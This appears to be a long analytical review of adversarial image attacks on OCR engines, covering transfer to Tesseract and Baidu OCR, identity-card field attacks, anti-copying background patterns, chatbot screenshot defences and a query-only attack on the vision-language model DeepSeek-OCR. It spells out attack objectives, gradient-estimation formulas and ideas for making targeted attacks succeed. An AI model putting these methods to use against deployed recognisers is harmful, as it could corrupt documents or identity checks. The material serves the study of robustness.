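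| Variant | Source: target text | Source: any error | Tesseract: target text | Tesseract: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfined | 92.4 | 93.7 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Inside a watermark outline | 60.8 | 61.4 | 19.0 | 88.0 |
| Inside the outline, darkening only | 52.5 | 53.2 | 19.6 | 88.6 |
| Inside a grey watermark pasted on first | 55.1 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Around the edges of the letters | 87.3 | 88.0 | 19.6 | 83.5 |
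| Plain watermark without an attack | – | 37.9 | – | 17.1 |

Chen and Xu's "any error" column presumably gives the share of images whose output changed in any way. The formula they print for it can't be the one they used, because it counts every targeted success twice. It adds the number of images that produced the target text to the number whose output differed from the output on the clean image, then divides by the total. The unconfined attack would then score about 186% on the source model, but none of the published figures exceeds 100%.

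On that reading, the source model misread 148 images under the unconfined attack, and it read 146 of those as the target sentence. Tesseract misread 133 of the 158, but it read only 31 of those, fewer than one in four, as the target sentence.

This contradicts the general claim that adversarial text images don't transfer between OCR engines, but not the 2018 result on GOCR, the older Tesseract and OCRopus, all of which apply a threshold, unlike Tesseract 4's network. Song and Shmatikov's account doesn't rule out that those engines also output some wrong text.

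The 19.6% is also higher than one might expect for exact transfer to a network with a different design. Choosing look-alike characters as targets probably helped. In speech recognition, targeted attacks transferred far more often when the target was already the source model's second choice, and a character that looks like the original is a likely second choice for an OCR model.

In another respect, the measure is strict, because an attack succeeds only if the whole line matches the target. An attack that made Tesseract read "left" as "right" may still have counted as a failure because Tesseract misread some other character. Noise that covers the whole line makes this more likely. An attacker who only wants to change one digit in a date might accept such an output, but Chen and Xu don't report how often the altered character came out as intended.

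A gap between wrong and chosen text can also appear on a single engine. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes white-box attacks on TrOCR, a transformer-based OCR model. Nearly invisible noise turned its output into nonsense, but the best targeted attack succeeded on only 25.7% of images. That attack aimed for the model's tenth most likely choice, which is presumably much harder to reach than a look-alike. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, likewise found it much harder to rewrite text in a controlled way than to degrade it. On Chen and Xu's source model, however, the gap was only about one percentage point, and it widened to 65 points when they ran the same images through Tesseract.

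### Learned transfer or intolerance of noise?

Chen and Xu offer two explanations for Tesseract's errors. The noise may disturb features that both networks rely on, or Tesseract may simply be unable to handle noise. Only the first would mean that the attack exploits a weakness the two models share.

Their own figures give some support to the second explanation. When they confined the attack to a watermark outline, the source model misread 97 images and Tesseract misread 139, so Tesseract misread at least 42 images that the source model still read correctly. With darkening only, the number is at least 56. These errors aren't transfer in the usual sense, because the perturbation hadn't caused an error on the source model. These images had also gone through all 1,000 steps, so they probably carried the most noise. A failed attack might still push an image in a harmful direction, though, with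 Tesseract failing sooner than the source model.

For some of its errors, Tesseract may have rejected the image and returned no text rather than wrong text. An empty output would count as an error in Chen and Xu's table because it differs from the output on the clean image. They don't say how many outputs were empty.

Tesseract also does badly on noise not designed to mislead it. Hegghammer (2021), in *OCR with Tesseract, Amazon Textract, and Google Document AI*, added blur, watermarks, stains and other artificial noise to 322 scanned English book pages. Across all versions of the pages, Tesseract's word error rate was 34.8%, compared with 18.7% for Amazon's service and 14.2% for Google's. On the pages without added noise, Tesseract could compete with both. It was especially sensitive to "salt and pepper" noise (scattered black and white pixels).

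Other tests support this. *Augraphy* (2022), which presents a program for adding realistic printing and scanning damage, reports that Tesseract's word accuracy fell by an average of 52% on 15 documents that people could still read. *Efficient, Lexicon-Free OCR using Deep Learning* (2019) reports very poor results for Tesseract on text over a background texture. The damage in both tests was probably heavier than a change of 0.2 per pixel, so these results show that Tesseract is sensitive to noise in general, but not how it would respond to random noise as faint as Chen and Xu's.

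The plain watermark changed the image more than the attack inside a watermark outline did, by all three measures of distortion that Chen and Xu report. The mean squared error, for example, was 0.0034 for the plain watermark and 0.0020 for the attack. Yet Tesseract misread only 17.1% of the images with a plain watermark, compared with 88.0% of the attacked ones, so the amount of change alone can't explain the difference.

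Tesseract may tolerate the plain watermark but fail on the attack because the two have different textures. The plain watermark is an even grey that leaves the letters untouched, whereas the attack produces speckles that also run across the letters. Such speckles might cause errors even if nobody had optimised them. The source model misread 37.9% of the images with a plain watermark, more than twice as many as Tesseract, so neither engine is simply more fragile than the other.

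Chen and Xu don't report how well Tesseract read the clean sentences, but the plain watermark results also limit how common ordinary misreadings could be. If Tesseract had often misread the clean sentences, it would presumably have misread them under a watermark too, so ordinary misreadings can't account for much more than 17% of the images.

Chen and Xu report no control that separates learned transfer from intolerance of noise. One such control would randomly shuffle the pixel changes in each finished perturbation within the same region. This would keep the L2 distance and the largest change the same but destroy the pattern the optimiser had found. If Tesseract still misread 84% of the images, the optimisation would have contributed nothing to the untargeted result. If the rate fell to 20%, most of the errors would have come from the pattern.

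*Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) concerns models that extract information from forms and receipts using the words and their positions on the page. Perturbations computed on one model lowered other models' scores by up to 7.9 percentage points, while random shifts had almost no effect. This random control makes it reasonable to attribute the loss to the attack, even though the loss is much smaller than the one Chen and Xu measured.

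A shuffled control would also help explain the targeted successes. Four of the five variants produced the target sentence on Tesseract for 30 or 31 images, although their success on the source model ranged from 83 images to 146. If stronger attacks on the source led to more targeted transfer, the Tesseract counts should differ more. Perhaps the same 30 or so sentences worked each time because their characters are so similar to the antonym's that almost any disturbance makes Tesseract read the antonym. Chen and Xu don't publish results for individual sentences, so this is a guess.

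The variant with the pasted watermark never produced the target text on Tesseract, even though every image caused an error. Part of the watermark may have turned black in the binary copy that Tesseract uses to find lines of text. Chen and Xu give the watermark a grey value of 0.3. If this means it darkens white paper by 0.3, the plain watermark has a brightness of 0.7, and a mid-grey threshold would turn it white. The attack can then lower the brightness by another 0.2, to 0.5, which just reaches the threshold. Black fragments around the letters could disturb the line finding or appear in the output as extra characters, and either would prevent an exact match.

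### Blur and compression on the unchanged source model

Chen and Xu also tested whether ordinary image processing could defend the source model. They processed the finished adversarial images in several ways and gave them back to the same model. This is in effect a second transfer experiment, because only the processing before the recogniser changes.

Subtracting the targeted rate from the "any error" rate gives the share of images with some other wrong text. For the unconfined attack, the outcomes in per cent were:

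| What happened to the image | Target text | Other wrong text | Correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 pixels | 51.3 | 7.6 | 41.1 |
| Average blur, 2×2 pixels | 44.3 | 18.4 | 37.3 |
| JPEG compression at quality 20 | 38.6 | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| Salt and pepper noise on 2% of pixels | 4.4 | 94.9 | 0.6 |
| Median blur, 3×3 pixels | 2.5 | 96.8 | 0.6 |
| Sent to Tesseract instead | 19.6 | 64.6 | 15.8 |

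Average blur replaces each pixel with the average of a block of four. If the attack darkened one of the four by 0.2 and left the others alone, the average changes by only 0.05. If it darkened one and lightened another by the same amount, the two changes cancel. The blur only softens the letters. This is why a mild blur brought back the correct text for about a third of the images.

JPEG compression at quality 20 discards a lot of fine detail. It also restored the correct text for some images, but nearly a third came out as a wrong text that the attacker hadn't chosen. A perturbation can thus be too damaged to produce its target but still strong enough, perhaps together with the damage from compression, to cause an error.

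Median blur does more damage. It replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the 3×3 block around it. A vertical stroke one pixel wide fills only three of the nine, so the middle value is white and the stroke disappears, while a stroke two pixels wide fills six and survives. The source model's training images are only 32 pixels high, so a complicated Chinese character has little room for thick strokes. Chen and Xu write that this blur damages the text so badly that OCR no longer works.

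Median blur cut targeted success from 92.4% to 2.5% but raised the share of images with an error to 99.4%, so it isn't a good defence. These errors are also weak evidence about the adversarial perturbation, because the model might have misread the clean sentences just as often after the same blur. Chen and Xu don't report that comparison, so the control is missing here as well.

The salt and pepper row has a similar explanation. When 2% of the pixels turned black or white at random, the source model misread almost every image, but hardly ever as the target text. So Tesseract is not the only engine that is extremely sensitive to scattered specks.

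Tesseract's results fall between those for JPEG compression and median blur. A second engine with the same recogniser as the source but different preprocessing (a different P in g(P(x))) could therefore produce the same pattern of many errors and few targeted successes. Tesseract scales every line to the height its network expects, which mixes neighbouring pixels much as a blur does. We can't tell from the transfer figures alone how much of the loss comes from such steps and how much from Tesseract's different network.

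Success on the source model also poorly predicted how well a perturbation survived processing. After JPEG compression, the unconfined attack still produced the target text for 61 images, down from 146. For the attack confined to letter edges, the number fell only from 138 to 89, making it the most successful variant after compression. When the attack could only darken pixels inside a watermark outline, the number fell from 83 to 75. The confined attacks may be more robust, as Chen and Xu suggest, but they may also have succeeded only on easier sentences. Either way, success rate on the source model is not enough to choose a method by when an unknown engine is expected to compress or resize the image.

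These rates may not hold for English. *Deciphering the Underserved* (2024) tested OCR by large language models and found that blur raised the word error rate for Urdu from 24% to 34%, while English text stayed almost free of errors. It attributes the difference to blur doing more harm to visually intricate scripts. Chinese characters are intricate too, so the error rate on Tesseract and the damage from median blur could well be lower for English words.

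### The follow-up attack on English text

*FAWA*, a follow-up by Chen, Sun and Xu, moved the watermark attack to English. Their source engine was Calamari, an open-source program whose network combines convolutional layers with an LSTM layer and CTC. The new method places the watermark automatically. It first runs an attack that can change pixels anywhere in the image, then puts a watermark over the largest region that changed. A second attack changes only the pixels inside the watermark.

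The method produced the exact target text for every image, even when the target was a random dictionary word of the same length. An attacker with full access therefore isn't limited to look-alikes if readers will accept a visible watermark. Chen, Sun and Xu report results only on Calamari, with no transfer test. Their method needed about 60% less perturbation than unconfined attacks. The smaller perturbation is harder to notice, but less of it may survive another engine's preprocessing.

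To test how strongly noise beside a letter affects the network's reading of it, the researchers moved the watermark about ten pixels to the right, off the letter they wanted to replace. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 36% and 45% in four fonts and to 83% in Courier, and the attack needed about 18 times as much perturbation. A recurrent network's use of context therefore gives an attacker some influence from beside the letter, but most of the effect comes from pixels on the letter itself.

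The researchers also measured the effect of a plain watermark. Calamari had read all the clean images correctly, but the watermark reduced its accuracy to 77% in Georgia, 75% in Times, 72% in Arial and 53% in Helvetica. In Courier, whose strokes are thinner, accuracy fell to 7%, and about two-thirds of the wrong outputs were too short because letters were missing. If another engine misread a watermarked word in Courier, it would therefore be almost no evidence of transfer, but if it output the exact target word, that would be strong evidence. A misreading in Georgia would be better evidence of untargeted transfer than one in Courier, because the watermark alone causes fewer errors there.

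Some of the watermarks are in colour, which makes the black text easier for people to read but adds another way for transfer to fail. OCR engines usually convert colour to grey first, and the attack assumes this formula:

grey = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue

The researchers set red to 255 and blue to 0, then choose the green value that gives the grey they need. For the grey of their basic watermark, about 174, green has to be about 166. An engine that averages the three colours would get about 140 instead, so the watermark would be darker and hide more of the text. Because all the variation is in the green channel, differences in brightness inside the watermark would also shrink to 57% of their intended size, which would weaken the perturbation.

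## From published models to commercial OCR services

Commercial OCR services give customers only black-box access, so customers cannot look up how the engine scales a line or converts colour to grey, as they can with Tesseract or Calamari. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (2024) treats the move from white-box to black-box attacks as a problem for future research. Some researchers have nevertheless tried adversarial images on commercial services, and others have designed background patterns meant to stop many engines from copying a text.

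### Five scene-text models

Scene-text recognisers read words in photographs, such as shop signs and street names. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, attacked five of them. Three (CRNN, Rosetta and STAR-Net) use CTC. The other two (RARE and TRBA) use an attention mechanism, which generates the text one character at a time. For each character, the model gives the most weight to the part of the image that seems relevant, and it also takes into account the characters it has already output. The probability of a text t with n characters is therefore

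p(t | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

An attacker can use −log p(t | x) as the loss, as with CTC. Unlike with CTC, a wrong character early in the word changes what all the later predictions are conditioned on, so one error may lead to others.

The researchers allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and stopped each attack as soon as it worked on the source model. With full access, they got every model to output a target word that differed from the true one in two letters for more than 99% of images. They then gave the images made for one model to the other four. The average success rates over seven sets of real photographs, in per cent, were:

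| Source model | CRNN | Rosetta | STAR-Net | RARE | TRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | – | 25.1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.0 |
| Rosetta | 11.9 | – | 9.1 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| STAR-Net | 15.2 | 16.3 | – | 19.4 | 9.8 |
| RARE | 16.3 | 14.4 | 10.4 | – | 9.1 |
| TRBA | 13.6 | 14.4 | 9.5 | 15.8 | – |

The average over all 20 pairs is about 15%, even though the conditions favoured transfer. All five models had trained on the same 14.4 million artificial word images. Each also received a single word already cropped from its photograph, so differences in locating the text couldn't cause failures. Preprocessing still differed somewhat, since RARE straightens distorted words before reading them, but most of the failures probably come from the recognisers.

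The type of decoder seems to have made little difference. Pairs with the same type average 14.9%, and pairs with different types average 14.7%. The highest rate in the table is for images made for a CTC model and tested on an attention model. This is further evidence against Xie and colleagues' conclusion, from their speech experiments, that perturbations don't transfer between CTC models and models that generate text step by step.

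Xu, Chen and colleagues don't say whether a transferred image had to produce the target word or just any error. They also don't say how they treated words that the receiving model misread without an attack. TRBA misread about 15% of the clean words on average, yet its rate in the table is 6.2% for images made for Rosetta. The rates therefore can't be the share of all images that were misread.

### The test on Baidu OCR

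The researchers also tried their images on Baidu OCR, a commercial service. They made adversarial versions of 800 images from the seven sets, using CRNN and TRBA as source models. The success rates on Baidu, in per cent, were:

| Source model | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 26.70 | 22.31 |
| TRBA | 25.05 | 20.90 |

None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of images out of 800, so they may be averages over the seven sets.

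"Targeted" here means that the attack aimed for a chosen word on the source model. The researchers don't say whether Baidu ever output that word, and they show only one example for each of the four cases. In the two targeted examples, Baidu read "wrappers" as "wrapper" and "graphic" as "9raphic". Neither looks like a chosen target. If the targets had two letters replaced, as in the main experiment, the target for "wrappers" would still have had eight letters, and the target for "graphic" would have differed from the original in two letters.

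We also can't tell how many of the errors the perturbations caused, because the researchers give no error rate for Baidu on the clean images. Photographed words are hard to read, and all five of their own models misread many of them. The researchers also note that Baidu's character set may differ from their models', which could produce mismatches without any real misreading.

The perturbations from TRBA's targeted attack were more than twice as large, by L2 distance, as those from its untargeted attack, which could stop sooner. Yet the success rate on Baidu rose only from about 21% to 25%. Baidu may have misread many of the words even without the perturbations, although a larger perturbation doesn't necessarily cause proportionally more errors.

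### Identity cards

A different group, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), tried to improve on these rates in *Research on Black-box Attack Algorithm by Targeting ID Card Text Recognition*. They mention a later attack on Baidu's scene-text service that reached about 40%, but it needed repeated queries and the probability of each character, which many services don't return. They wanted perturbations that would transfer without either, and they counted any wrong output as a success.

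The researchers generated artificial Chinese identity cards to avoid using anyone's personal data. They trained two recognisers on the text fields. Both had CTC and LSTM layers, but one used ResNet-34 as its convolutional network and the other used MobileNet-v3. Both were more than 99.8% accurate on clean fields.

Their attack combines several published techniques with the momentum method that Chen and Xu had used. At each step, the attacker makes slightly altered copies of the image by changing its size or brightness or by adding small random changes, then computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part common to all copies and a part that varies randomly between copies. Averaging over 25 copies keeps the common part and shrinks the random part to about a fifth. The attacker hopes that what stays constant across copies on the surrogate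 model will also matter to another model, but a weakness can be stable across copies and still be specific to the surrogate.

The attack also smooths the gradient, so that neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts and resizing cancels less of the perturbation. Smoothing over a wider area raised the average success rate on the receiving model by 6 to 9 percentage points.

The table below gives success rates in per cent for images made on the MobileNet model. The first column lists the most any pixel could change, out of 255 brightness steps.

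| Limit | ResNet model, momentum only | ResNet model, combined attack | Baidu, names | Baidu, card numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.1 | 4.7 | – | – |
| 16 | 27.1 | 40.0 | – | – |
| 32 | 58.8 | 89.4 | – | – |
| 48 | 89.4 | 97.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 91.8 | 100 | 15 | 11 |
| 80 | 98.8 | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| 96 | – | – | 86 | 82 |
| 128 | – | – | 100 | 100 |

With full access, the momentum method succeeded on every image at a limit of 4 steps. Transfer between the two local models required a much higher limit. At the lowest limits, the success rates on the receiving model probably don't reflect transfer. In the reverse experiment, where the MobileNet model was the receiver, all seven methods tested scored 7.06% at a limit of 4, with the same average number of wrong characters. This would happen if the model misread a few images for other reasons.

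The researchers also tried two more receiving models, one with an attention decoder and one a transformer. With perturbations limited to 8 steps, the combined attack had a success rate of about 70% on both. They conclude that such models easily mistake noise for text, but they don't report either model's accuracy on clean images. When the limit doubled to 16, the success rate fell to about 65%. If the perturbations had caused most of the errors, doubling their strength should have raised the rate, so the two models may have read even clean cards badly.

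The researchers tested 100 altered names and 100 altered card numbers on Baidu's identity-card service, pasting each altered field back into a full card. At a limit of 48, nearly all the images fooled the other local model, but only 2% fooled Baidu. The local models had the same training data and received each field already cropped. Baidu's service finds the fields on the card, crops and scales them, and reads them with a network trained on other data. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in models and training data. Preprocessing could also explain part of it, and their experiment doesn't separate these causes.

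The 2% also provides the comparison missing from the scene-text test. Baidu read at least 98% of these fields correctly despite moderate noise, so ordinary misreadings can't explain the 46% or the 100% further down the table. The table doesn't show whether the optimisation mattered, however. Changes of up to 128 steps can turn white paper mid-grey, and random noise that strong might also have stopped Baidu from reading the card.

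Noise this strong also makes the text hard for people to read, so the researchers changed only the background. This lowered the average success rate on Baidu by less than two percentage points. The noise still reaches the edges of the letters, so the result doesn't contradict Chen, Sun and Xu's finding that a watermark loses much of its effect when it is placed away from the letter.

Some errors may have arisen before recognition. In the researchers' pictured examples at a limit of 128, Baidu returned a wrong name and no card number, because it hadn't detected the number field. The researchers had computed the perturbations on recognisers, which have no detection step, so a large enough perturbation can apparently disrupt a part of the engine the attacker never modelled.

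The perturbations also worked after being printed and photographed. The researchers printed ten cards that had already fooled Baidu and photographed each with a phone at three distances and in three lighting conditions. In all 90 photographs, Baidu got both the name and the number wrong but read the other fields correctly. Since those fields went through the same printer and camera, poor photographs can't explain the errors. The researchers had included changes in size and brightness in the optimisation to prepare for these conditions, but they didn't print cards made without those changes, so we can't tell whether they were necessary.

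### Background patterns that hide text from OCR

People can also use adversarial changes to protect a text. A publisher may want customers to be able to read a page on screen but not copy it by running OCR on a screenshot. Any OCR error serves this purpose, and readers may accept a patterned background as long as the text stays legible. But the publisher doesn't know which engine someone will use to copy the page, and computing a new perturbation for every page would be slow.

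*Universal Adversarial Watermarking for Text Image Protection via Template-based Underpainting* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern that works on any page. Two kinds of square tile, each 30 pixels wide, repeat across the background and leave the letters unchanged. One kind stands for 0 and the other for 1, so their order can also encode a hidden message that identifies the source of a leaked copy.

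The researchers optimised the tiles against CRAFT, a text detector. A detector finds the areas of an image that contain text, and a recogniser then reads them. CRAFT outputs a map D with the probability that each pixel belongs to text. The main part of the objective is to find the tiles B that minimise

average of ‖D(R(x_B))‖²

Here x_B is a random page with the tiles arranged at random behind its text, and R resizes the page by a random factor. The value is smallest when CRAFT finds no text anywhere. The pages vary in wording, font and dimensions, and their letters are between 15 and 45 pixels high. Song and Shmatikov's perturbations only had to work on one line of text, but these tiles have to work on average over all this variation, so they can't depend on the details of any one page.

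A second term in the objective pushes CRAFT's intermediate layer outputs for the full page to match those for the pattern alone. This term is meant to keep the tiles from overfitting to CRAFT's final output.

Yan and colleagues measured how much of each detector's performance remained once the pattern was in place. Recall is the share of the true text area that a detector finds, and precision is the share of the detected area that really is text. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. They made the same comparison for UDUP, a similar repeating pattern from 2023 that carries no hidden message. The values below are percentages of each detector's score on clean pages:

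| Detector | Recall left | Precision left | F1 left | F1 left with UDUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (source) | 0.1 | 27.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| DBNet | 76.7 | 28.1 | 41.2 | 37.3 |
| EasyOCR | 67.6 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| PAN++ | 56.5 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 55.8 |
| PSENet | 60.2 | 86.3 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| EAST | 63.7 | 38.7 | 48.2 | – |
| TextBoxes++ | 70.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 | – |
| TCM | 49.0 | 29.8 | 37.0 | – |

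The pattern hides almost all text from CRAFT, but the other detectors still find about half to three-quarters of what they found before. These figures don't show how much of the text a copier would recover, because a recogniser may read a partly detected line correctly or may lose the letters at the edges.

The tiles were optimised to hide text, but DBNet's main error is mistaking much of the background for text. The pattern therefore disturbs both detectors but causes a different error in each. Similarly, Chen and Xu's images made Tesseract output wrong text, but rarely the chosen text.

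The study also includes a control that Chen and Xu's lacks, in which tiles of random noise replace the optimised ones. PAN++ kept 97.8% of its recall with the noise tiles and 56.5% with the optimised tiles. Most of the effect on PAN++ therefore comes from the optimisation, even though the researchers optimised the tiles on a different detector.

The pattern darkens the background by an average of 9%, or about 23 brightness steps, which gives the page a grey texture. A fainter pattern works less well. At 6%, CRAFT kept about 12% of its F1 score, compared with 0.2% at 9%. For pages that someone might photograph from a screen or from paper, the researchers raised the average darkening to 12%.

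The pattern can darken each background pixel by at most 100 steps, so its darkest value on white paper is 155. With ink near 0 and an average background of about 232, Otsu's method would put the threshold near 116, and binarisation would turn the whole pattern white. The pattern would therefore probably have no effect on the older Tesseract, which binarises before it looks for lines. Yan and colleagues' results are for neural detectors that receive grey or colour images, so they don't apply to every engine that a copier might use.

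The researchers also tried the pattern on the OCR functions of WeChat and QQ, two Chinese messaging apps, and on ChatGPT-4o. They report that all three failed to detect the text or locate it correctly, but they show only one example for each and give no rates.

### Visual defences against chatbots

In *Legibility vs. Extractability*, Nguyen, Tran and Huynh (2026) of Auckland University of Technology tried simpler defences to stop students from giving screenshots of test questions to chatbots, and got less encouraging results. They presented the work at a conference in July 2025, so the models they tested are more than a year old.

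They designed three fonts with increasingly distorted letters, which borrow features from Chinese and Japanese characters. They also tried colours that change over time, coloured lines that move across the text, and a "cloud blur" that keeps the page blurred except around the mouse cursor. The approximate shares of text that each chatbot read correctly, with readability ratings from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), were:

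| Text | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Claude | Gemini | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Font 1 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Font 2 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Font 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2 |
| Changing colours | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Moving lines | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Cloud blur | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fonts, colours and lines have little effect on modern OCR tools. That is true of Gemini and mostly true of DeepSeek and Claude, but ChatGPT failed on all three fonts and on the moving lines. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain ChatGPT's failures or give the model versions or the number of images, so the differences between chatbots may not be reliable.

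The cloud blur worked on all four chatbots because a screenshot captures the page at one moment, when most of it is blurred. A person who had only the screenshot would presumably struggle as well. The "easy" rating applies to readers who can move the cursor.

For the other defences, the researchers distorted the letters by hand or with general rules. They didn't compute the changes against a model, so these aren't adversarial perturbations in the sense used for Tesseract or Baidu. A recogniser that has learned from varied fonts and backgrounds may already cope with such distortions. An optimised pattern like Yan and colleagues' could therefore still disrupt the same chatbots, though a single picture of ChatGPT-4o failing is weak evidence that it would.

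Someone copying the text can submit the same screenshot to several chatbots and keep the best answer. Three of the four chatbots read almost nothing in Font 3, but Gemini read about 90%, so the text was effectively unprotected. A protective pattern has to work on every engine the copier can use, whereas someone attacking a particular company only has to fool the engine that company uses.

### Larger changes and looser aims

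The attacks that transferred well made much larger changes than Song and Shmatikov's. On a 300 by 36 pixel line that is nine-tenths background, an average darkening of 9% gives an L2 distance of at least 18 when pixel values run from −1 to 1. That is about six times the average in the 2018 word experiment, and the changes on the identity cards that fooled Baidu every time were even larger. Tesseract would probably have rejected many images with that much noise. A rejection defeats an attempt to turn "hire" into "fire", but it protects a page from copying as well as any other error does.

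Neither the identity-card attack nor the background patterns had to make the receiving engine output a particular text. The scene-text study did include targeted attacks, but it doesn't report how often they produced the chosen words on Baidu. The evidence from commercial services therefore supports the claim that adversarial images can cause errors on an engine whose design is unknown, but there is almost no evidence on whether an attacker can choose the text that engine outputs.

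Optimising over varied copies of an image allowed attacks to transfer with smaller changes to the image. On the local identity-card models, the combined attack reached 89% at a limit of 32 steps, while the momentum method needed 48 steps to match it. At 80 steps, the two were almost equal. Xu, Feng and colleagues report only the combined attack for Baidu, so it isn't clear how much the added variation helped there.

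## Attacking DeepSeek-OCR from its output text alone

The attacks on Baidu's services relied on transfer from the researchers' own models. An attacker with access to the target engine could instead query it and use the outputs to improve the image. Sun and colleagues tried this in August 2026 on DeepSeek-OCR, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in October 2025. Their method uses only the text the engine returns. In a small pilot, the method didn't meet their success threshold on any page.

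### From a page to generated text

DeepSeek-OCR is a vision-language model. An encoder turns the page into a list of vectors called vision tokens, and a language model generates text from them. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a design that reads whole pages without a separate step to cut out lines.

In the mode that Sun and colleagues attacked, the engine cuts a large page into two to nine tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. It also makes a view of the whole page that measures 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The encoder then processes each view in three steps:

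1. A network taken from SAM, a model for outlining objects in pictures, divides the view into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The whole-page view has 4,096 of them.
2. Two convolutional layers reduce the number of tokens by a factor of 16, to 256 for the whole page and 100 for each tile.
3. A larger network taken from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, relates the remaining tokens to one another.

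A page with six tiles therefore becomes 6 × 100 + 256 = 856 vision tokens. Each token represents 64 by 64 pixels on average, which can hold several small letters. Tesseract 4's network, by contrast, outputs a set of probabilities for every three pixels along a line.

The decoder is a language model with about 3 billion parameters, of which 570 million are active at a time. It generates text from the vision tokens, a prompt and the text it has already generated. Without an attack, it decodes about 97% of the text correctly when the page has fewer than ten text tokens per vision token, and about 60% when the page has 20.

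Wei and colleagues describe resizing, padding and tiling for DeepSeek-OCR but no binarisation, so faint grey changes can reach the encoder. They reach it twice, once in a tile and once in the whole-page view, usually at different scales. The possible errors also differ from those of a CTC network, which can't output more characters than it has columns. A generative decoder continues until it produces an end marker or reaches its length limit, so it can repeat a sentence many times or stop halfway down the page.

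### A search guided by the output text

Query attacks on classifiers often use the model's confidence, but *decision-based* attacks use only its final answer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced one called the Boundary Attack, which starts with a heavily altered image that the model gets wrong and then reduces the alteration while keeping the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't fit OCR, because a page of text has no fixed set of labels and so no obvious boundary between them.

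They instead measure how similar two output texts are:

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts, and M is the total length of the passages that match. "Hire" and "fire" share "ire", so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. The attacker tries to lower a loss based on this similarity. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the similarity between the new output and the clean output. In a targeted attack, it is 1 minus the similarity between the new output and the target text.

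Without access to the network, the attacker can't compute the gradient of this loss, but can estimate it. For each estimate, the attacker draws a random direction u, which contains one random number for every colour value in the image. The attacker then submits one image shifted slightly along u and another shifted the opposite way. If the loss is lower on one side, that is the better way to go. With q random directions, the estimate is

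g = (1/q) · Σ [L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)] / (2h) · uᵢ

where L is the loss and h sets the size of the shift. Sun and colleagues used four directions, which take eight calls to the engine, and a ninth call to check the updated image. Twenty such rounds and one call for the clean page add up to 181 calls.

The number of calls per round doesn't depend on the size of the page, whereas testing pixels one at a time, as SCAR does, could take millions. However, the estimate gets less accurate as the page gets larger. For a smooth loss with d adjustable values and q directions tested per round, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(q/d). A page of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels has 4.2 million colour values, so with four directions the cosine is about 0.001, which makes the estimate almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Following it may still lower the loss, but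 each step uses most of the permitted pixel change on directions that don't help.

The large step size makes this worse. The attack updates the image with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each value separately. At the chosen learning rate of 0.03, Adam's first step changes nearly every value that isn't already pure black or white by about 7.65 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The main experiment allowed a change of at most 8. The first update therefore adds something close to random noise at almost full strength, and the remaining 19 rounds mostly determine which pixels are reversed.

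### How rounding and JPEG hide the signal

The estimate is useful only if the two shifted images produce different texts. Before each call, Sun and colleagues round the image to 8-bit values and save it as a JPEG at quality 95, as someone sending an image to an online service might. Either step can remove the difference between the two images.

If a pixel with a value of 200 is shifted to 200.1 in one image and 199.9 in the other, both values round to 200. When the shifts are typically a tenth of a brightness step, rounding returns almost every pixel to its original value, so the engine receives the same image twice and the estimated gradient is zero. When h is one full step, about 62% of grey pixels change after rounding.

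JPEG then describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amount of each one. It usually rounds fine patterns more heavily, and random pixel-to-pixel noise contains a lot of them. Larger shifts can survive both kinds of rounding, but the attacker is then comparing images that are further apart and learns less precisely which small change would help. Sun and colleagues considered shifts of up to four brightness steps, half the total change the attack allows.

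Even when the images still differ, the engine may return the same text for both, which is particularly likely to defeat a targeted attack. Suppose the clean output has 4,000 characters and the attacker wants to change one digit. The loss starts at 1 − 7,998/8,000, or 0.00025, and usually stays there until that digit changes, so most pairs of images give no information about how to change it. If a shift causes an error elsewhere on the page, the loss rises, which steers the attack toward avoiding that error rather than changing the digit.

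An attacker might get around this by adapting the Boundary Attack, an option Sun and colleagues don't consider. To make the engine read "hire" as "fire", the attacker could start with an image that really shows "fire" and gradually make it look like "hire", keeping only changes after which the engine still outputs "fire". Each change requires only a yes-or-no check of one word in the output. This method would avoid the flat starting point, though it might need far more than 181 calls.

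### Results of the pilot

Sun and colleagues completed untargeted attacks on nine English pages, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. None succeeded, where success meant that the engine returned some text and that this text's similarity to the clean output was at most 0.05. In the targeted runs on Chinese pages, the output didn't change.

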